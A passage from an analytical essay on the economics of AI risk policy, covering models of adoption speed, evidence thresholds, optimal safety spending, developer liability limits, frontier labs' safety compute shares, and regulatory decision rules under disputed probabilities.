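The timetable depends heavily on the inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman start the two technologies at equal quality, so the early gains from switching are small and a modest risk of disaster outweighs them. With their figures, the first sector should switch in about year 18 in the slower case and year 9 in the faster one. A new technology that started with a clear lead would spread sooner. They set the probability of disaster at 20 percent by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms. They ask readers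 to treat their conclusions with caution. Their dates are less robust than their findings that gradual adoption is best and that firms will move too fast if they bear only part of the damage.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gets a different answer by changing one assumption. In his model, people can discover the harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. A planner chooses how much to adopt in each of two periods.

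Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period but does damage of 100 per period if the technology is harmful. Ignore discounting. Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 10 percent. Now suppose there are two periods, and full adoption in the first would reveal any harm in time to withdraw the technology before the second. At a 15 percent probability of harm, the first period loses 5 on average (10 − 15). The second gains 8.5 on average, because the planner continues only in the 85 percent of cases where the technology is safe. The total is a gain of 3.5, so adopting to learn whether the technology is harmful is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. In this example, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 18 percent.

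If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, learning from use is riskier, because whatever part of the economy adopts a harmful technology stays exposed. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 8 percent should start with about 64 percent of the economy, but would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn. One who puts it at 11 percent should start with about 45 percent, but would adopt nothing if there were nothing to learn.

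Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. He finds these effects on first-period adoption, relative to a case with no learning:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes to light through use | faster | slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
| Harm comes to light without use | no change | slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

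The two models therefore differ in whether they assume that learning depends on adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it does not, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption may help society learn, though it may also increase the risk.

For frontier AI, the answer depends on the harm. Gans suggests that laboratory testing suits products that behave the same way in a test as in use, as many medicines do. He thinks it works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students may when AI can write their essays. To learn how chatbots affect schooling or loneliness, researchers will need to observe real users. But they can test under controlled conditions whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and nobody should want to learn that from use, because it would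 mean waiting for an attack.

Gans also assumes that full adoption reveals harm within one period and that the damage is bearable while the planner learns. He focuses mainly on misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and treats catastrophic risk separately. His argument for speed is strong when a harm shows up quickly and people can undo it. It weakens if the harm takes years to appear, and fails if the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe.

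Several economists favour a controlled middle course. In his column *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing development. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either let a developer release a system immediately or require a restricted trial first, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, study an investor who learns faster by investing more but can never withdraw the money, and find that under some conditions the best plan is to invest gradually.

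In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that perform well in the worst case when a regulator does not know how developers learn about harm. They found that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, can give the best worst-case guarantee. Such a limit does not require agreement on which learning model is right, but someone still has to set its level.

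### The dispute over demanding evidence first

In 2024, critics of AI regulation increasingly called for "evidence-based policy". Transformer reported at the time that many of them also opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, and doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. In an essay that year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors took a more qualified position, writing that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

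Suppose a government refuses to act until a danger is more likely real than not, a threshold of 50 percent. In the example at the start of this section, that threshold is right only if late protection would prevent at least 57 percent of the loss, compared with 60 percent for early protection. A government that demands 95 percent certainty is assuming that late protection would work almost as well as early protection. The qualification about highly committal policy is better justified, because a commitment that is expensive to abandon has a large S and should face a higher threshold.

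Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for evidence both delays action and distorts what governments act on, because some harms are much easier to measure than others and companies choose which results to publish. Evidence also accumulates slowly for dangers that have no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-25 chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights 69 percent of the time, so nine safe flights are only weak evidence against a danger of that size.

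Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI risk with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years calling for more research while the harm continued. They place similar phrases from 1965, 1990 and 2024 side by side. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. It is weaker evidence that critics of AI regulation are wrong, because the historical examples are all dangers that proved real. People also asked for more evidence about suspected dangers that later came to nothing, but people rarely remember those requests as scandals.

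The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is their distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules and describe the main burden of a registration rule as some unnecessary paperwork. A burden that small is plausible for registration but less so for mandatory outside assessments, which take time and skilled staff.

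Bommasani and 19 co-authors, many of them from the earlier group, moved close to this position in a July 2025 article in *Science*. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. They also proposed agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which policies, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response. The two groups now differ little on measures that produce evidence, but Casper and colleagues are more worried about delay, while Bommasani and colleagues are more concerned that evidence be credible before policymakers rely on it.

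In this argument, a study's speed matters more than the amount of evidence it provides. Waiting for the study in the example is worth 170p. If a faster study let late protection prevent 40 percent of the loss instead of 20, waiting would be worth 370p. Results that arrive too late to act on have no value for the decision, however good the study is.

Others worry more about bad rules persisting than about delay. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should rely on existing regulation until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Several members of Congress warned that SB 1047 could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Even the prospect of regulation may do harm. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants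 fell by 35 percent when it became possible that product liability law would be applied more widely. The drop does not show how much patients lost, but it suggests that firms react before a rule exists.

AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* disputes the claim that precaution is usually premature. But a poor early rule that is hard to repeal has a real cost, which the formula can include. Suppose a rule costs 5 a year and has the same effects as the protection in the example. If it lapses after the one-year study unless legislators renew it, it wastes 5 when the danger is not real, and legislators should adopt it if the probability that the danger is real is at least about 1 percent. That threshold rises to about 7 percent if repeal takes six years, and to about 20 percent if it takes 20 years. Legislators therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence before adopting a rule they cannot easily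 repeal, and less reason to wait when they can make the rule expire.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock urge governments to make radical efforts to widen their options before transformative AI arrives, because technology often moves faster than law. Their argument depends on transformative AI being possible. It also shows why option value can favour acting early, since a government without trained inspectors or legal powers when the evidence arrives has few options left.

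## Setting the size of the commitment

The examples so far gave protection a fixed price, so the only questions were whether and when to buy it. In practice a government can usually choose how much to spend. The standard economic rule is to keep spending until another pound would reduce the expected loss by less than a pound. Cheap and effective measures tend to come first, so each extra pound usually buys less protection than the one before. To find the stopping point, the government needs to estimate the expected loss and how quickly spending reduces it.

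### Jones's model of spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He compared AI to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high. Jones accepts that the analogy is loose and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount.

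In his model, one typical person stands for the whole country and divides income between consumption and protection for ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and it has diminishing returns. If R is the risk without spending, A the share of it that spending could remove, q the fraction of that share that a full year's GDP would remove, and X the total spending in years of GDP, then

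remaining risk = R × [1 − A + A × (1 − q)^X].

With Jones's baseline values of R = 1 percent and A = q = 0.5, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it only to 0.625 percent.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | judgement |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | half | none to all | guess |
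| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP | half | 0 to 99% | guess |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | judgement |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | figure used by US agencies |

Jones gives an approximate rule for the share of GDP to spend each year, where T is the number of years until the danger arrives:

spending share ≈ willingness to pay − 1 / (q × T).

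Willingness to pay is the value, in years of income, of the lives expected to be lost to the avoidable part of the risk. Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old at $10 million. In ten years that person will have about 30 years left instead of 40, which reduces the value to $7.5 million, or about 120 times a year's consumption after discounting. Multiplying 120 by a 1 percent risk, half of it avoidable, gives a willingness to pay of 0.60 years of income.

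The subtracted term is larger when spending works poorly. In the baseline it is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.20, so the rule gives 0.60 − 0.20, or 40 percent of GDP a year. This approximation is accurate only when spending is small, because it ignores that people value their remaining income more as they give up more of it. The model's exact solution is 15.8 percent. With half the risk, the rule gives 0.30 − 0.20, or 10 percent, and the exact solution is 8.3 percent.

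The rule gives zero once willingness to pay falls to 0.20. At baseline effectiveness, that happens when the risk is about a third of 1 percent (120 × 0.33 percent × one half = 0.20), though the exact threshold is about 0.24 percent. The rule would also give zero at a risk of 1 percent if a year's GDP removed a tenth of the avoidable risk instead of half, because the subtracted term would then be 1.0.

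Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. These results depend on the ranges he chose, which make a nearly useless programme as likely as a nearly perfect one, so the share of runs that favour heavy spending is not the probability that heavy spending is right.

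### What ten years of spending costs

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to undercount the cost of the spending. Its formulas express the value of life in years of income but count the spending as if it lasted one year instead of ten. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP. By Jones's figure, the avoidable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, and the spending removes two-thirds of it, a benefit of 0.4 years of GDP. The recommended programme would therefore cost about four times its benefit.

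Counting all ten years of spending has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At a risk of 1 percent, the best amount to spend becomes zero, because spending a whole year's GDP would only halve a loss worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, saving 0.3. Spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4 percent, and Jones's 8.3 and 15.8 percent of GDP become the answers for risks of 5 and 10 percent. A rough recalculation of the main simulations gives zero in more than four runs out of five, or in about half when the risk ranges up to 10 percent.

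The corrected model still supports heavy spending for anyone who thinks the danger is large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the estimates are not specific to the next ten years. He also considers counting a future generation as large as the present one, which triples the stakes and would lower the corrected threshold to about 0.8 percent. But his claim that a 1 percent risk justifies large spending even for selfish people no longer holds after the correction at his baseline effectiveness.

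### The price of removing the risk altogether

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) reached even larger sums with a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider a time when AI can do all economically valuable work and has taken over the main decisions in society. They compare a future in which that AI may kill everyone with one in which it is certainly safe, but people give up a fixed share of their consumption every year forever. The share that makes the two futures equally good is the most that safety is worth.

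If the economy would grow by 30 percent a year and people discount the future at 3 percent, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year. Removing two 1 percent risks, one immediate and one that would strike after 50 years, is worth about 25 percent. Across all the growth and discount rates tested, removing the two smaller risks was worth at least 12 percent.

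These results assume a person to whom each doubling of income is worth the same, which Growiec and Prettner consider conservative. In their model, people who value each further doubling less would give up nearly everything to avoid extinction, and would usually prefer not to build the technology at all. Under the attitude to risk they consider realistic, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the risk is higher, delay protects people better than any safety budget.

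The large numbers are less certain than they look because they depend partly on how the model values being alive. In the conservative case, the benefit of living depends on how far consumption exceeds the level at which life is worth no more than death. The published figures imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, which suggests that the model counts consumption in dollars and sets that level at one dollar a year. If the level were $1,000 a year, avoiding the 10 percent risk would be worth 75 percent of consumption instead of 87.5 percent. With growth of 5 percent instead of 30 percent, the same change would lower the figure from 71 to 42 percent, which is still large.

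### Spending whose effect nobody has measured

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They calculate the value of removing a risk completely, without accounting for how well spending works, so their result alone does not justify spending that much on a particular programme. On their main assumptions, removing a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth about 19 percent of consumption a year. Lowering the risk only to 0.9 percent would be worth about 2 percent.

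Jones includes the effectiveness of spending, but he had to guess it. Nobody has spent anything near a year's GDP on AI safety, and nobody can run the experiment twice to see whether spending changed the outcome. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but estimating the probability of extinction from those results takes judgement.

Safety research may also speed up the development of more capable models, which would offset some of its benefit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data may not show whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety.

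A decision-maker who cannot estimate how effective a programme will be can still calculate how effective it would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose a country spends 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or a tenth of one year's GDP in total. Using Jones's value of life, about 120 years of income, the programme justifies its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.1 / 120, or about 0.08 percentage points.

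| Risk of extinction without the programme | Share of the risk it must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

If the risk is 1 percent, the dispute narrows to whether spending 1 percent of GDP on the best available projects could reduce that risk by a twelfth. People may still disagree, but they can argue about specific projects.

The method is less useful for small budgets. Jones's figures put the value of 340 million American lives at about $2,300 trillion. A $10 billion programme would then pay for itself if it cut the probability of extinction by one part in 230,000, which is too small a change for any study to detect. Almost any proposal passes such a test. The Tamiflu business case had the same weakness. These models can show that a few billion dollars is not an absurd amount to spend on a danger this size, but they cannot help a government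 choose between $10 billion and $20 billion. To make that choice, officials have to look at what the next billion would buy and whether there are enough trained people to use it.

### A ceiling on what a firm should spend

Firms face a similar problem when deciding how much to spend on preventing cyberattacks. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm that knows its expected loss from a breach and can make a breach less likely by spending on security. Spending has diminishing returns and never reduces the probability to zero. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of a breach, the paper finds that the firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the expected loss, however well the spending works.

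One of the families consists of curves on which each equal amount of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, as in Jones's model. Suppose the expected loss is £100 million.

| Cost of halving the remaining expected loss | Best total spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £19 million | £7 million |
| £10 million | £28 million | £14 million |
| £25 million | £37 million | £36 million |
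| £50 million | £24 million | £72 million |
| £70 million or more | nothing | £100 million |

The firm's best level of spending is highest when the cost of protection is moderate. It is lower when protection is cheap, because a small sum removes most of the loss, and when protection is expensive, because each pound achieves little.

If a firm's expected loss is L and spending z reduces it to L × e^(−az), the firm should spend until the next pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound, which happens at z = ln(aL) / a. As a share of L, this is ln(k) / k, where k = aL. The share is largest when k = e, about 2.72, where it equals 1/e, or 36.8 percent.

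The ceiling also applies to Jones's model. The avoidable expected loss in that model is 0.6 of a year's GDP, so total spending should not exceed 0.22 of a year's GDP, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. At a risk of 10 percent, the ceiling would be 22 percent of GDP a year. This limit is useful because it holds however effective the spending is, though it still requires an estimate of the risk.

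The Gordon-Loeb ceiling requires smooth, diminishing returns. Some protections do nothing until they are complete, as when a secure building still has one unguarded door. If a £60 million building would prevent an entire expected loss of £100 million and half a building would prevent none of it, the firm should spend £60 million, well above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, but a firm that would go bankrupt after a breach may reasonably spend more.

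### Harm larger than the firm can pay for

Gordon and Loeb's calculation counts only the firm's own losses. Weak liability law accounts for part of the gap between those losses and society's. Another part would remain even if courts held the firm liable for everything, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes.

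*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, about $132 billion in total. Suppose a developer with that much money faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion, and that each $1 billion a year it spends on safeguards halves that chance.

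| | The public | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1,000 billion | $132 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Expected saving from the first dollar | about $6.90 | about $0.91 |
| Best spending per year | $2.8 billion | nothing |

The developer would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it only 91 cents. If halving the probability cost $0.5 billion, the developer would spend about $0.4 billion, and the public would want it to spend about $1.9 billion.

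The comparison leaves out the value of the business, which shareholders could also lose. Anthropic could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters reporting. Owners who expected an accident to destroy that value would have good reason to guard against a $1 trillion harm. But their incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds what they own, so a $5 trillion accident and a $50 trillion accident would cost them the same. The incentive is also weaker if nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer's model.

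Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue or to pay. The owners and managers would die too, so they have a personal reason for caution, but each would be weighing only their own life and not the billions of others. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people who decide whether to deploy the system may be unusually willing to take risks. Governments can narrow the gap by requiring developers to adopt safeguards or carry insurance. They can also pay for protection themselves, and Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

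### What developers and governments spend now

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power. In the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni writes that about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. For research done by AI, the figure was 12 percent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because they count computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Soni describes the company's disclosures as among the most detailed public views of how leading developers work.

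The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not state how much the company spends on safety research and describes the returns on that investment as unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's total computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that went to safety, the sum was about $360 million, or 4 percent of the total bill. This rough estimate assumes that one week in July was typical and that both sources count the same things as research. It also excludes salaries and grants.

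For comparison, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its reference case that safety receives 5 percent of all computing. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give safety research 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then, over four years.

| Published figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 6% of research computing, one week in July 2026 | work mainly for safety | money, staff, the list of projects, other weeks |
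| OpenAI: 20% of computing secured by 2023 | a pledge over four years | how much it has delivered |
| UK AI Security Institute: up to £4 million in seed grants | grants to outside researchers | the institute's own staff and testing |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion | a pledge to several causes | the part for AI risks |
| World, 2020: about $50 million | work on catastrophic risks from AI | anything since |

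The last figure comes from a 2022 estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite, and it is far out of date. Anthropic alone may now spend several times as much on safety computing in six months. These figures can't be added together because they mix pledges with spending and computing with grants.

They are still enough to compare with the models. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. If ten developers each spent what Anthropic is roughly estimated to spend on safety computing, the total would be about $7 billion, or 0.02 percent of GDP. No plausible change of definition would close that gap. Whether the gap amounts to underinvestment depends on the probability of the danger and on what the extra money could achieve.

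Definitions matter much more for comparing one developer with another. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 percent of its research computing purely for safety and another 10 percent for work that improves both the product and its safety, such as making models follow instructions reliably. Under Anthropic's rule, the laboratory would report 6 percent. A rival doing the same work could count both kinds and report 16 percent. If a regulator set a minimum safety share without specifying whether shared work counts, it would mostly change how laboratories label their work.

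## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are disputed

Every calculation so far began with a probability, but people who have studied the most serious risks from AI do not agree on one. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the 25th and 75th percentile estimates in a 2023 forecasting study differed by a factor of about 100. If protection takes a long time to put in place, a government can't wait for the experts to agree, so it needs a rule for choosing while they still disagree.

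In the earlier example, early protection prevents 60 percent of a possible loss of £1,000 million, and protection bought after a year-long study prevents 20 percent. The table gives the total cost of each choice at the original price of £30 million and at a price of £290 million.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Price 30: buy now | 430 | 30 |
| Price 30: wait for the study | 830 | 0 |
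| Price 290: buy now | 690 | 290 |
| Price 290: wait for the study | 1,000 | 0 |

At a price of 290, a government that waited for the study would not buy protection even if the study confirmed the danger, because late protection saves only 200. It would bear the whole loss. Suppose also that the government trusts two experts, who put the probability of the danger at 0.2 percent and 20 percent.

### Four rules

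The earlier sections compared options by expected loss, using an agreed prior, which is a single probability that the government settles on before new evidence arrives. Under this rule, the government buys now if that probability is above 7.0 percent at the lower price or above 48.3 percent (290 ÷ 600) at the higher one.

At 290 both experts' estimates fall well below the threshold, so the government should wait whichever expert is right. At 30 the answer depends on how officials combine the two estimates. The ordinary average is 10.1 percent, which favours buying. The geometric average, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is 2 percent, which favours waiting. Some forecasters prefer the geometric average for estimates that differ by large factors, but a minister who wants to buy the protection has an obvious reason to prefer the ordinary average.

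The worst-case rule does not use probabilities. The government picks the option whose worst outcome costs least. It therefore buys at a price of 30, where the worst outcome costs 430 if it buys and 830 if it does not, and at a price of 290, where the figures are 690 and 1,000.

The rule can also discourage precaution. If the protection might not work at all, the worst outcome of buying it at 30 is that the danger is real and the protection fails, which costs 1,030. Going without protection costs at most 1,000, so the government refuses to spend 30 on something that might save 600. The firm that Ferrari and colleagues modelled invests less under ambiguity for the same reason. It judges each investment by the least favourable possible future, in which business conditions improve most slowly. Worst-case reasoning therefore favours spending when the danger is uncertain but discourages it when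 the protection might not work, and Britain had both doubts about Tamiflu.

Minimax regret handles that case better. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the government could have achieved had it known the facts. The government works out the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option with the smallest. Gan, who applies the rule to AI, credits it to Leonard Savage (1951) and Charles Manski (2004). At a price of 30, buying brings a regret of 30 if the danger is not real, and waiting brings a regret of 400 if it is, so the government buys. If the protection might fail, the largest regret from buying is still 30, compared with 570 from doing without.

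Under a precautionary threshold, the government acts whenever it cannot rule out a probability above a set level. If the level is 5 percent, the second expert's estimate of 20 percent triggers the purchase. Several AI developers followed this approach, known as precautionary activation, when they added safeguards in 2025. It works well for cheap safeguards. But the rule does not depend on the price, so a government that set its level with a price of 30 in mind would also buy at 290 or 2,900.

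The rules differ widely in the highest price at which the government would buy early protection:

| Rule | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, probability 0.2% | 0.8 |
| Expected loss, probability 20% | 100 |
| Minimax regret | 300 |
| Worst case | 600 |
| Precautionary threshold of 5% | no limit |

### How minimax regret can fail

At a price of 290, the largest regret is 290 for buying and 310 for waiting, so a government that follows the regret rule buys. It buys whatever the experts believe, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Yet if the evidence pointed firmly to 1 percent, buying would cost 294 on average (the price plus 1 percent of the remaining loss of 400) and waiting would cost 10. A government that faced 100 unrelated dangers of this kind would pay 29,000 for protection to reduce its average total loss from 1,000 to 400.

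With two options and two possible outcomes, the option that minimizes the largest regret is always the one with the lowest average cost when each outcome has a probability of 50 percent. The worst-case rule in the original example is equivalent to giving the danger a probability of 100 percent. A government that adopts either rule to avoid arguing about probabilities has therefore assumed a probability without noticing, and few people would defend 50 percent for a danger that has never occurred.

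Adding an option that nobody would take can also change the rule's choice. Suppose officials also consider closing an existing disease surveillance service, which would save 30 if the danger is not real and raise the total cost to 1,500 if it is. Closing the service has a largest regret of 810, so the government rejects it. But the best result in the harmless case is now a gain of 30 instead of zero. That raises the largest regret of buying protection to 320, while the largest regret of waiting stays at 310, so the government now waits, although it has learned nothing about the danger or the protection.

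If the government can buy part of the protection for part of the price, it would buy about 52 percent under the regret rule, which limits the largest regret to 150. At a probability of 1 percent, this hedge would cost 157 on average, compared with 10 for buying nothing.

### Regret over the range in dispute

A better approach is to calculate regret over the probabilities that experts actually defend. At each of these, the government works out the average cost of each option and compares it with the cheapest option at that probability. Using the two experts' estimates as the ends of the range gives:

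| Price | Option | Average cost at 0.2% | Average cost at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | buy now | 30.8 | 110 | 29.1 |
| 30 | wait | 1.7 | 166 | 56 |
| 290 | buy now | 290.8 | 370 | 288.8 |
| 290 | wait | 2 | 200 | 0 |

The government buys at a price of 30 and waits at 290, without deciding which expert is right. Under this version of the rule, it would pay up to about 45, which is between the limits of 0.8 and 100 that the two experts would recommend separately.

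The disagreement now concerns who counts as a credible expert. If the government also listened to someone who put the probability at 60 percent, the highest price would rise from 45 to about 170. Because one opinion can have such a large effect, advocates on both sides have a reason to recruit extreme forecasters, so a government should choose its panel of experts before it knows the price of the protection.

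### A speed limit for technology

A regulator of a new technology usually sets limits on a firm instead of buying the protection itself, and the firm may know more than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for the rule that gives a regulator in this position the best guaranteed result.

In one model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm decides in each period how far to develop or deploy it, and can never reverse what it has done. The firm and the regulator both learn as the technology is used more widely and as time passes, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly how much risk it will accept.

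The best rule they find is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a cap on the level of the technology, and the firm pays no tax as long as it stays under the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, then raises the cap as good evidence arrives.

Suppose, for example, that one more step of deployment is worth 10 to society, and the same to the firm, if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 90, of which the firm bears 40. On average, society gains from the step if the probability of harm is below 10 percent, but the firm gains if it is below 20 percent.

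| Regulator's estimate of harm | Firm's private estimate | What happens under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | the firm takes the step, as the regulator would |
| 8% | 25% | the firm holds back, and society is better off |
| 15% | 15% | the cap stops the firm, which would have gone ahead |
| 15% | 5% | the cap stops a step worth 5 to society |

If the firm goes slower than the cap allows, it must have worrying information. Since the firm is the less cautious of the two, the regulator would also have wanted to slow down. The firm's private information can therefore only improve on the regulator's own plan, so the guaranteed minimum is what that plan achieves. In the last row, the firm has good news that the regulator lacks, and society loses the benefit of that step until the regulator learns it too.

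Without a cap, the danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Years without a disaster lower the firm's estimate of harm from, say, 19 to 11 percent. The firm would stop only above 20 percent, so it expands at every stage. Society would have preferred to stop every time, because its threshold is 10 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo expect this pattern where harms are rare and extreme, because years without a disaster then make people more confident without showing that the technology is safe. They contrast it with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's argument that releasing AI gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make it safe. Gradual release protects society only if the firm stops when society would want it to.

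Among rules with an equally good guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never want to revise later, as Koh and Sanguanmoo prove for technologies with a finite number of possible levels. Under other such rules, for instance one that adds taxes or rewards below the cap, the regulator would at some point do better by changing the terms. A firm that expected this could adjust its behaviour to get easier treatment. A rule that needs no binding promise is valuable because governments can seldom bind their successors. But the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, and a new government that cares less about the harm could raise the cap.

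Two other assumptions limit the rule's use. The first is that the regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce the cap, which is easier for the number of users than for the abilities of an unreleased model. The second is that the firm and the regulator start from the same probability of harm. The rule protects a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns, but the regulator still needs a prior to calculate the cap. In the example above, a regulator who believed the 0.2 percent expert would allow the step at once, while one who believed the 20 percent expert would not. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them are still open questions.

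They add that the result still holds if slower growth also gives people more time to make the technology safer. The main unknown in two papers by Gan is how much that time improves safety. Like the work on speed limits, these are preprints, papers circulated before peer review.

### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Jones asks how much a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI. Gan asks how a single laboratory should best divide its computing power among capability research to make the next model stronger, safety research to make models less likely to cause harm, and serving customers.

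The model covers the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, during which the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory divides this power between capability research (50 percent), customers (45 percent) and safety research (5 percent). The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which has a 75 percent probability at full speed.

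The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan states that the results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main results for lower values.

Part of the hazard comes from each month that a dangerous model is in operation, and part from each step to a stronger model, however quickly the laboratory takes it. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both parts. A month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A larger share increases the speed of learning as follows:

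speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what staff learn from studying models in use. The square root gives diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent nearly triples the computing power for safety but speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

Gan then limits the services customers may lose to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table compares ways of using this allowance. Capability research keeps its 50 percent in all of them, so no model arrives late.

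| Plan | Safety share | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% |
| Constant larger share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| High share, then one cut | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

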